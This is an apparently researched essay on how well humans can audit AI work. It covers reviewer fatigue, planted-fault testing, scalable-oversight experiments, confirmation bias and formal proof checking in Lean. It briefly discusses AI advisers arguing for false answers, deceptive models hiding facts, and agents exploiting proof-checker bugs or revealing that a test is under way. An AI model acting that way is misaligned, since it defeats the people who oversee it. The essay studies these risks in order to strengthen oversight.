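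For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Several worried that their skills were fading, and one was less concerned about coding ability for its own sake than about being able to supervise AI safely. A senior engineer felt protected by having learned "the hard way" but would have worried more earlier in their career, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

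Others disagreed. One believed AI had sped up their learning, and another admitted their skills were declining but expected to recover them if they needed to. The employees did not answer anonymously, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Nobody tested their reviewing before and after they started using AI. Approving AI's work plausibly makes experienced programmers worse at checking it, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people stop paying attention.

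### Can a better-designed job fix this?

Much of this evidence is about a badly designed job, in which a busy person answers dozens or hundreds of one-line questions a day. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating an expert's attention as scarce. They suggest, for example, that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate. If the agent had changed both the line that writes to the log and the setting that makes the log public, the payroll engineer would see the two changes together.

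The higher rejection rate for plans gives this some support. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of old and new code approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands, less often. But making fewer decisions does not necessarily make them better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Approving a plan has a similar weakness, since it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do later.

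Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If a tool learned from a tired engineer's approvals to always allow certain commands, it would keep allowing those commands even after the engineer had rested.

Rotating reviewers and enforcing breaks should help with fatigue. Yu and colleagues suggest rotation, along with a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals by one person. As a rough estimate from the Claude Code figures, a break that fully restored a tester's alertness would bring the detection rate from 5 per cent back to 17, so most of the dangerous commands would still get through. Anthropic did not test whether breaks restore alertness.

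The usual remedy for declining skill is practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or a simulator if that was impractical. Some of Anthropic's engineers already solve an occasional problem by hand to stay sharp. But practice takes time away from reviewing. If the payroll company's engineers spent one day in five writing code without AI, they could read an average of 240 changes a day instead of 300, and would have to detect 75 per cent of the bad ones instead of 60 per cent to catch as many as before. The company would have to accept less reviewing time now to prevent a decline in skill that it may not be able to detect.

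Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that all this is premature, because people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas with an agent the user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan already under way. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to do it. A company would need to measure its own reviewers to find out.

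### Measuring detection with planted faults

Planted faults can keep reviewers alert and also measure how well they detect faults. The share of planted faults that reviewers find is an estimate of their detection rate. Approval rates can't be used to estimate this. The Claude Code experiment was a test of this type, with one planted fault per person.

Suppose the payroll company hides six faults a day among the 300 changes its engineers read. After 50 working days it has planted 300, and the engineers have found 180. The estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of:

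1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.055

The true rate for faults of this kind is therefore probably between 54.5 and 65.5 per cent. This is precise enough to detect a fall to 13.6 per cent, but not to judge individual engineers. If ten engineers share the work equally, each has seen 30 planted faults, and the margin for each engineer is about plus or minus 17.5 points. The company also has to count how many good changes the engineers reject, because someone who rejected everything would score 100 per cent.

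Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a fault could be given a break, rotated or retrained. They caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to do well on the measure instead of reviewing well. Bainbridge worried that artificially raising a machine's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. In a control room, operators who distrust the automation may redo its work and overload themselves. A little extra distrust does less harm in an audit, where the point is to look for mistakes, but engineers who suspect a planted fault in every change will read more slowly.

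The margin of 5.5 points accounts for chance but not for differences between the planted faults and the agents' real mistakes. If half of the real mistakes are of kinds the company did not plant, and the engineers recognise only 10 per cent of those, their overall detection rate is 35 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), far below the bottom of the measured range. Planting thousands more of the same faults would narrow the margin without correcting this error. The company can vary the faults and update them whenever it installs a new model, but it can plant only mistakes that somebody there already understands.

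## Can people judge work that is beyond their own competence?

Planted faults can't show how a company's reviewers would handle work that none of them understands. Researchers study this by having non-experts check work on questions whose answers experts already know. In a design called sandwiching, the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and an expert or an answer key then marks the results. A company's best engineers would be in much the same position as the non-experts if a model overtook them, except that nobody could mark their results.

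### An encouraging first experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple experiment at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about 5,000-word stories that they could consult for only five minutes. They could question a language model however they liked.

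| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants said it helped to ask the model for facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. If these techniques produced the gain, people might be able to expose errors in subjects they don't know.

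The experiment was very small. Five people took each test, and the researchers excluded one from each for beating the model without help. The exclusions made sense because the design needs people who know less than the model, but they left only four people per test. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Even so, their combined vote on the exam questions was right only 81 per cent of the time when its confidence was 99 per cent. Bowman and colleagues did not think that simply talking to a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones.

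### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Those who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered wrongly), and participants did best when they hadn't consulted it at all. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. Hard questions lead to longer conversations, though, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examining the model was useless.

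A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. Suppose people knew a share k of the answers and guessed among four options on the others. They scored 57.2 per cent alone, so:

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.572, which gives k ≈ 0.43

If they copied the model instead of guessing, they would score about 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 76 per cent, since the model was also right 57.2 per cent of the time when asked directly. The real participants scored 75 per cent. Deference could therefore account for the entire gain without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people always know when they know an answer, and that the model does no better on the questions they know than on the others.

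The strategy would not have helped with the stories, because nobody had time to read them. In that task, participants checked the model by asking it for quotations and looking them up, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers.

A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest scores higher than the model alone only if they know the answers to some questions it gets wrong. In the calculation, people add about 18 percentage points by correcting the model on those questions (0.43 × 0.428). If a later model correctly answers every question they know, they will score exactly what the model scores and correct none of its mistakes, even if they still answer 43 per cent of the questions themselves.

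This failure would be hard to see in a company's records. If 99 per cent of the payroll agent's changes are sound, an engineer who defers to it makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time. That figure rises with every new model, even though the engineer never catches a bad change.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answer already. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language.

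For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right, and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research, without other AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also had a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer.

GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants scored 74 per cent without the guidance and 73 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research, yet they did no better than if they had copied GPT-4 every time.

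The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they weren't following GPT-4 blindly. But many took finding no contrary evidence as confirmation. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

It can be reasonable to gain confidence from an unsuccessful search for errors. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer is 75 per cent likely to be right, and that research exposes one wrong answer in five but never condemns a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the probability that the answer is right goes up to 79 per cent:

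0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79

Averaged over all the wrong answers, however, this reviewer's confidence should fall from 75 per cent to about 63 (0.8 × 79), because the research exposes a fifth of those answers. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants must have been reading too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. They suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim had little to do with its mistake.

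Better guidance might have helped. When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, experts thought only 39 per cent of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, also describes an earlier experiment with 192 people. They could question an older model, GPT-3.5, but were not asked to search the web. Each answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of them. Participants scored 71 per cent, slightly worse than the model's 75. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but the wrong answer in about 100 cases where it had been right.

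In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had given a better answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Some people can evidently catch errors in a subject they don't know, but not reliably enough to make up for the good answers they rejected.

### When the model is better at almost everything

Participants in these experiments saw the model's answer before giving their own final one, which may be why they followed it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) first collected human and model answers separately. They compiled 1,886 questions on science, factual claims, long documents and detecting deception, and gave them to more than 420 laypeople and to GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model scored 68.9 per cent and the laypeople's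 majority vote scored 49.9 per cent.

The researchers then chose between the human and AI answers to each question according to how confident each was. Their best rules scored 69.3 per cent, an improvement too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong on 31.1 per cent of questions, and people answered fewer than a third of those correctly, or 8.9 per cent of all questions.

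A rule that always picked the right side would still have scored about 78 per cent. The actual rules scored far lower because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A company that asks people to check only the work its model is unsure about would have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, and their accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which could be due to chance.

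Breaking questions into smaller ones avoided this imbalance and helped a lot with long stories, but it did not help with detecting deception. The model wrote smaller questions about the topic of a suspicious conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Without help, people matched the model on one set of deceptive conversations (83 per cent against 82), apparently because they noticed social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. People may therefore be able to help detect deception, though they did worse than the model on the other two sets.

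*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

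In one of these studies, people identifying birds scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average.

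Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is too pessimistic. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis described conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. People who had both this feedback and explanations tended to do better with the AI than either the person or the AI did alone, although the estimate is uncertain. People who had explanations without feedback clearly did worse. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

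Planted faults could give auditors some of this feedback. But feedback requires somebody who knows the right answer, and nobody does when the work is beyond everyone's competence.

Average accuracy is also an imperfect standard for an audit, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Wrongly rejecting a sound change might waste an hour of the payroll company's time, while passing a bad one could expose everyone's salary. An engineer who makes the agent's work slightly less accurate overall could still be well worth employing if they catch some of its worst mistakes. The results from cases where the model was wrong are therefore more worrying, since that is when the audit is needed.

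### What expertise changes

Most of these participants were laypeople, but a company would use specialists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how well experts check AI-written arguments and programs in their own fields. The figures for law, Lojban and surgery are for individual sentences.

| Work checked | Flaws flagged | Sound work wrongly flagged | Flaws correctly explained |
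|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical questions, one clinician | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Legal arguments, one expert | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Lojban arguments, one expert | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Surgical arguments, three clinicians voting | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Short programs, one programmer | 98% | 1% | not measured |

Expertise clearly helps, and four of these detection rates are well above the 60 per cent assumed for the payroll company. The rates probably overstate the experts' ability somewhat. In law, Lojban and surgery, the researchers dropped every sentence their original reviewers had disagreed on, which removed the debatable cases. The programs were solutions to competition puzzles that stated clearly what each program had to do. A reviewer who thought one was faulty had to supply an input that made it fail, which is much easier than showing that a change to a payroll system will cause trouble next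 April.

The medical questions were harder because the researchers chose mostly ones that GPT-4 had got wrong. The clinicians who helped build the set could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but agreed with the official answer only 51 to 59 per cent of the time.

A set like this exaggerates how often clinicians would miss routine mistakes. But it may be a reasonable guide to auditing a strong model, since an improving model will stop making the easy mistakes first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that training a model to win human approval removes only the errors people notice.

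Expert reviewers miss many errors in other settings too. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos caught 44 per cent of its planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of its correct outputs. They also rarely acted on what they noticed, changing 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials of scientific peer review using human-written papers. Reviewers found about a third of ten major planted errors in one trial and an average of 2.6 out of nine in the other. Short training courses helped only a little.

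Experts also defer to AI on cases they could have judged themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

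Even experts who resist bad suggestions may not use good ones well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If a hospital had such doctors check the model, they would be judging work that was better than their own.

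Telling reviewers to expect errors has an uncertain effect. Partway through building the medical set for *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. One clinician then agreed with GPT-4 58 per cent of the time, down from 69, and with the official answer 58 per cent of the time, up from 46. The other clinicians' rates, taken together, did not change.

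### Newer models, more time and deliberate deception

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and even GPT-5-mini is a small one. Better models might explain their work more clearly, but they also have more knowledge that their reviewers lack. The 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment in which judges agreed more with a stronger AI adviser whether or not it was right. As a result, when researchers assigned the adviser a side at random, judges were less accurate with a stronger adviser.

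*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 non-experts with Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read the model's arguments and chose again. In one condition, a single adviser argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, which was the false one half the time. Participants' accuracy in that condition went from 51 per cent to 49 per cent, about the same as guessing.

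This also partly answers the complaint that most of these experiments involve honest mistakes. A model that is trying to deceive can choose which facts to leave out, so it should be harder to catch than one that is merely mistaken. But an adviser who is wrong half the time should make people suspicious, whereas a real model might be right about almost everything and deceive its reviewers once. Neither kind of experiment reproduces that situation, and I expect it would be worse for the reviewer than either.

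The effect of more time is harder to assess, because none of these experiments gave a reviewer several days, a team of colleagues and the freedom to run the AI's code, as a company could for its most important changes. More time ought to help people who know what to look for. But the freelancers' 20 minutes of research increased their confidence in wrong answers, so a longer search by someone who doesn't know what would count as an error could make the review worse.

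### Failing to find an error and failing to recognise it

A reviewer can miss an error because they don't notice it, or because they wouldn't understand that it was an error even if somebody pointed it out. As an example of the first, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it, but would see the problem immediately once someone mentioned it. Their example of the second is a safety argument that humans cannot understand at all.

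Most experiments measure only whether people end up with the right answer, so they don't separate the two. Some evidence suggests that finding the error is often the harder part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with a single human adviser, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

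The debates in Carro and colleagues' study come closer to testing recognition. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, so participants read a rebuttal as well as the case for the false statement. Accuracy rose from 41 per cent to 58 per cent. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic and half with a true one.

This is a real improvement, and the single adviser produced no comparable gain. But 42 per cent of participants still chose the false statement after reading a capable model's explanation of what was wrong with it. They had also read an equally capable defence of the statement, and some might have recognised the error without it. An auditor who asks an agent to respond to an objection would face a similar defence.

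When an engineer misses a planted fault, the payroll company could test whether they can recognize it when shown. It could present the faulty line alongside a harmless line from the same change, claim with equal confidence that each is faulty, and ask which claim is true. The false claim is needed because engineers shown only the real fault may agree that it is one without understanding why.

Suppose the engineers catch 60 of 100 planted faults and then, for each of the 40 they missed, choose which of two accusations is right. If they choose correctly for 30, when guessing would have given about 20 correct answers, they probably recognise about 20 of the missed faults and guess on the other 20. A tool that pointed to every fault could raise their detection rate from 60 per cent to about 80. To recognise the rest, they would need to learn more, or the company would need different reviewers.

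The test stops working when the company's experts can't agree on what counts as a fault. This happened in the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, where neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer to 97 of the 319 questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether those questions were too hard, the answer key was wrong or medical practice differed between countries, so they excluded the questions from the results. A company can't exclude changes its engineers disagree about, because it still has to decide whether to release them.

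## When can a weaker checker verify stronger work?

People can sometimes check work that they could never have done themselves. For example, someone who knows no shortcuts can look for two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, does not. Confirming the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. For well-chosen numbers of more than 600 digits, no published method can find the factors in a practical length of time, but a laptop can multiply the factors together in a fraction of a second.

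The check works no matter who supplies the answer. A mathematician, a lucky guesser and a dishonest AI model would all have to produce two numbers whose product is 8,051, and a wrong pair would fail however well they argued for it. The people who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes had no such check, so they had to decide whether to believe the answers.

Factoring allows such a check because the task is specified exactly (find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051) and a simple procedure can test the answer without further evidence. Nobody has proved that finding solutions is ever fundamentally harder than checking them. That is roughly the P versus NP question, which Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, calls the biggest unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. In practice, though, checking is often so much easier than finding that a weak checker can rely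 on the difference.

### Proving a fault and proving there is none

The 3-SAT problem shows a limit on what a weaker checker can verify. The task is to find a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". Anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list. But if somebody claims that no solution exists, there may be no short proof to check. Nobody knows a type of short proof that would work for every list that has no solution.

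Claims about software have the same asymmetry. An engineer at the payroll company can check a model's claim that a change exposes salaries by trying to open the file from outside. The engineer doesn't need to be as good as the model at finding leaks. To check a claim that the change exposes nothing, the engineer would have to rule out every way a salary could leak. Unfortunately, an auditor who approves a change is vouching for the second kind of claim.

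A formal proof can help verify a claim about every possible case, even when there are infinitely many. It reduces the claim to a finite list of steps, each simple enough for a machine to check.

### What the proof checker Lean does

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, and there are infinitely many of them, so nobody could prove it by checking them one at a time. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, too much for any human to digest, as the Hindustan Times reports in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 working days.

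Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that comes with a proof checker. A person or AI writing a Lean proof first writes definitions and the exact statement to be proved, and then the proof, usually as fairly high-level instructions. Lean expands these into a proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. For example, one rule derives B from A and "if A, then B", and the kernel checks that the two As are identical. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

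Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, which shows whether the author assumed something instead of proving it. None of this requires the kernel to understand what the Riemann Hypothesis means.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland posted results on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. He ran the checks with Claude Code, so Claude was helping to check a proof that it had helped to find. Anyone could repeat the checks, so readers did not have to trust Claude's opinion. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by the next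 day.

### What people still have to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

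Lean would catch that mistake indirectly, because nobody could prove the false statement. It wouldn't catch a mistake that made the statement too easy. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and a one-line proof would pass.

This audit was easy for the Riemann Hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed. The community put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that his code proved exactly that. People only had to understand a short statement and the library definitions behind it, because the machine could check the 17 million lines of code.

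Other statements are much longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry. The project produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions needed to understand the statement, including definitions of several rare groups that Mathlib doesn't yet cover. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

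Reading 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million cuts the work by a factor of about 7,700. An expert spending a minute on each line would need about 12 working days, which is practical, but somebody competent has to do it. Buzzard considers the proof's existence the best evidence so far that the definitions are right. It is good evidence against mistakes in the definitions that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that formalizing mathematics in a hurry could do lasting damage.

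A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main result when it doesn't. Also in October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

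Even when the statement is right, the written proof may differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. An AI translating a flawed argument into Lean may replace the flawed step with one that works. The theorem is then true and proved, but someone who learns the method from the written proof may learn something false.

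In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects to OpenAI's claim to have proved the existence of a quantum theory called pure Yang–Mills theory. He says the Lean code, which he doesn't dispute, establishes a weak kind of existence that the official description of the Millennium Prize problem specifically excludes. Settling that dispute takes a physicist or mathematician who understands the original question, because a proof checker can't do it.

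A correct proof may also use someone else's idea without credit. Scientific American describes an OpenAI result on packing balls in high dimensions that relied on an uncredited argument from a 2016 paper.

### Checking the checker

Lean's kernel is also software, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of a well-known conjecture about whole numbers passed both the kernel and an outdated version of the main independent checker, because each had its own bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers released a fix an hour after they received a minimal example of the kernel bug. This case is a reason not to multiply two checkers' error rates as if they failed independently.

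Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. But agents had become very good at finding bugs, so he set out to build a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

The result, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) points out that a faulty compiler could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, so that a bug in one compiler would probably not affect both versions. Several kernels, including these two, had accepted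 the Riemann proof by the day after its release.

People can therefore use a checker that a more capable system wrote, if a simpler program can check the proof that the checker works. They still have to trust the simpler program, but it is a small kernel that does not change with each new AI model, and thousands of people have a reason to look for its faults.

### What machine checking found in human mathematics

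The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Some of the best people in the field worked on it for decades, and many results depend on it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, rewrote the proof in Lean over 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as typos and missing assumptions, but 34 places needed more substantial repairs, about one for every 440 pages.

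The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese article about the project, a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and the agents found a group that contradicts it. Axiom repaired the gap with help from two of the experts whose work the classification rests on, and the theorem as a whole still holds.

That false step had been in print for 40 years, even though mathematicians are unusually careful readers and their subject has clearer standards of correctness than almost any other. So a comparison between machine checking and human audit shouldn't assume that competent humans catch every error. Where an exact specification exists, a simple machine can check work much better than experts can.

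### When the proof comes before the understanding

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs a time of at least 2^(cn), where n is the number of yes-or-no choices and c is some fixed number greater than zero. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows no faster than a constant times

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

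Divided by n, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below c however small c is.

The result came with a Lean proof. Two days later, Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity that he hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis had been refuted. He also noted that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but someone had to compare the two to know this.

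By then Anthropic had published its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Humans who had not found the result could evidently understand, restructure and explain it within days of seeing it.

Verification won't always be so quick. *Even more on AI and math* reports that an AI's solution to one of the writer's own open problems was superficially well written but very hard to read. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof in his area was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to need some time to digest it.

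A person can also follow every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours checking each step of a manuscript as a student in 1985. When his supervisor then asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. Checking the steps is enough to know that a theorem is true, but deciding what to do with the theorem, or noticing that the question was badly chosen, also requires understanding.

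Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, told AFP that AI now seems likely to do most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). He expected even this arrangement to last only until the following year.

### Work with no exact specification

OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, according to *Open No More* (2026), also on Computational Complexity. That low rate hardly matters when there is an exact checker, because failed proofs don't compile and people can use the successes without worrying about the rest. Without one, people have to sort the good work from the bad themselves.

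Suppose a research group tries several models on its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of a colleague. The group might find that a model got every calculation right but reused an old idea, stopped at its first attempt or buried the most important finding.

A benchmark of questions with fixed answers would miss these faults. Any of them would be very hard to test for, because whether something is important, for example, depends on what the readers already know and what they need to decide. Having the models grade the work would be a poor substitute, since models tend to favour their own output.

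This kind of hand grading is reliable only while the staff are better than the models at the group's work. Once a model overtakes them, their grades will be prone to the same errors as the human judgements in the earlier experiments.

Some research has results that can be measured exactly but involves ideas that nobody can specify as precisely. Suppose a company asks a model to invent an AI training method as good as the best one designed by humans. The model runs experiments and reports that its new method is a breakthrough, but on the agreed test the method achieves only a tenth of the gain from the human method.

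A manager who read only the report would overrate the method. Anyone who had the measured gain could correct this without knowing how to invent a training method. Companies that let AI do research can therefore audit the measurements even when they can't judge the ideas, as long as the model being audited doesn't choose what to measure. But a measured gain on one test doesn't show why a method works, or whether it will work on a larger model.

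### Tests also need an audit

Most software has tests instead of a formal specification. These tests run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* gives an AI model 500 real problems from public software projects and counts a problem as solved if the model's change passes the project's tests. It is called "Verified" because human programmers screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

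In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

A test can reject correct work by requiring something the problem description never mentioned. Suppose a payroll company asks for a warning when an employee's tax code is missing, and the test looks for the exact words "No tax code found". A change that displays "Tax code missing" does everything the company asked for but fails the test. If a tenth of a benchmark's tests have faults like this, a perfect programmer will score about 90 per cent. Scores well above that may be a bad sign, because a model that scores 98 has probably learned what the tests check for from somewhere other than the problem descriptions.

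Tests can also pass work that is wrong. If a function calculates tax from one of 365 dates and one of 100,000 salary levels, it has 36.5 million possible inputs, and 200 tests check about one in 180,000 of them. Careful programmers test the inputs where they expect mistakes, which catches more errors than choosing inputs at random, but a more capable model may make mistakes they don't expect.

### Can anyone specify security or harmlessness?

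Computer scientists do have an exact definition of one kind of secrecy, called noninterference. Imagine running the payroll program twice with the same requests from outsiders, x, on two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in the salaries. The program keeps salaries secret if outsiders see the same thing both times:

visible(D₁, x) = visible(D₂, x), for every x and every such pair of databases

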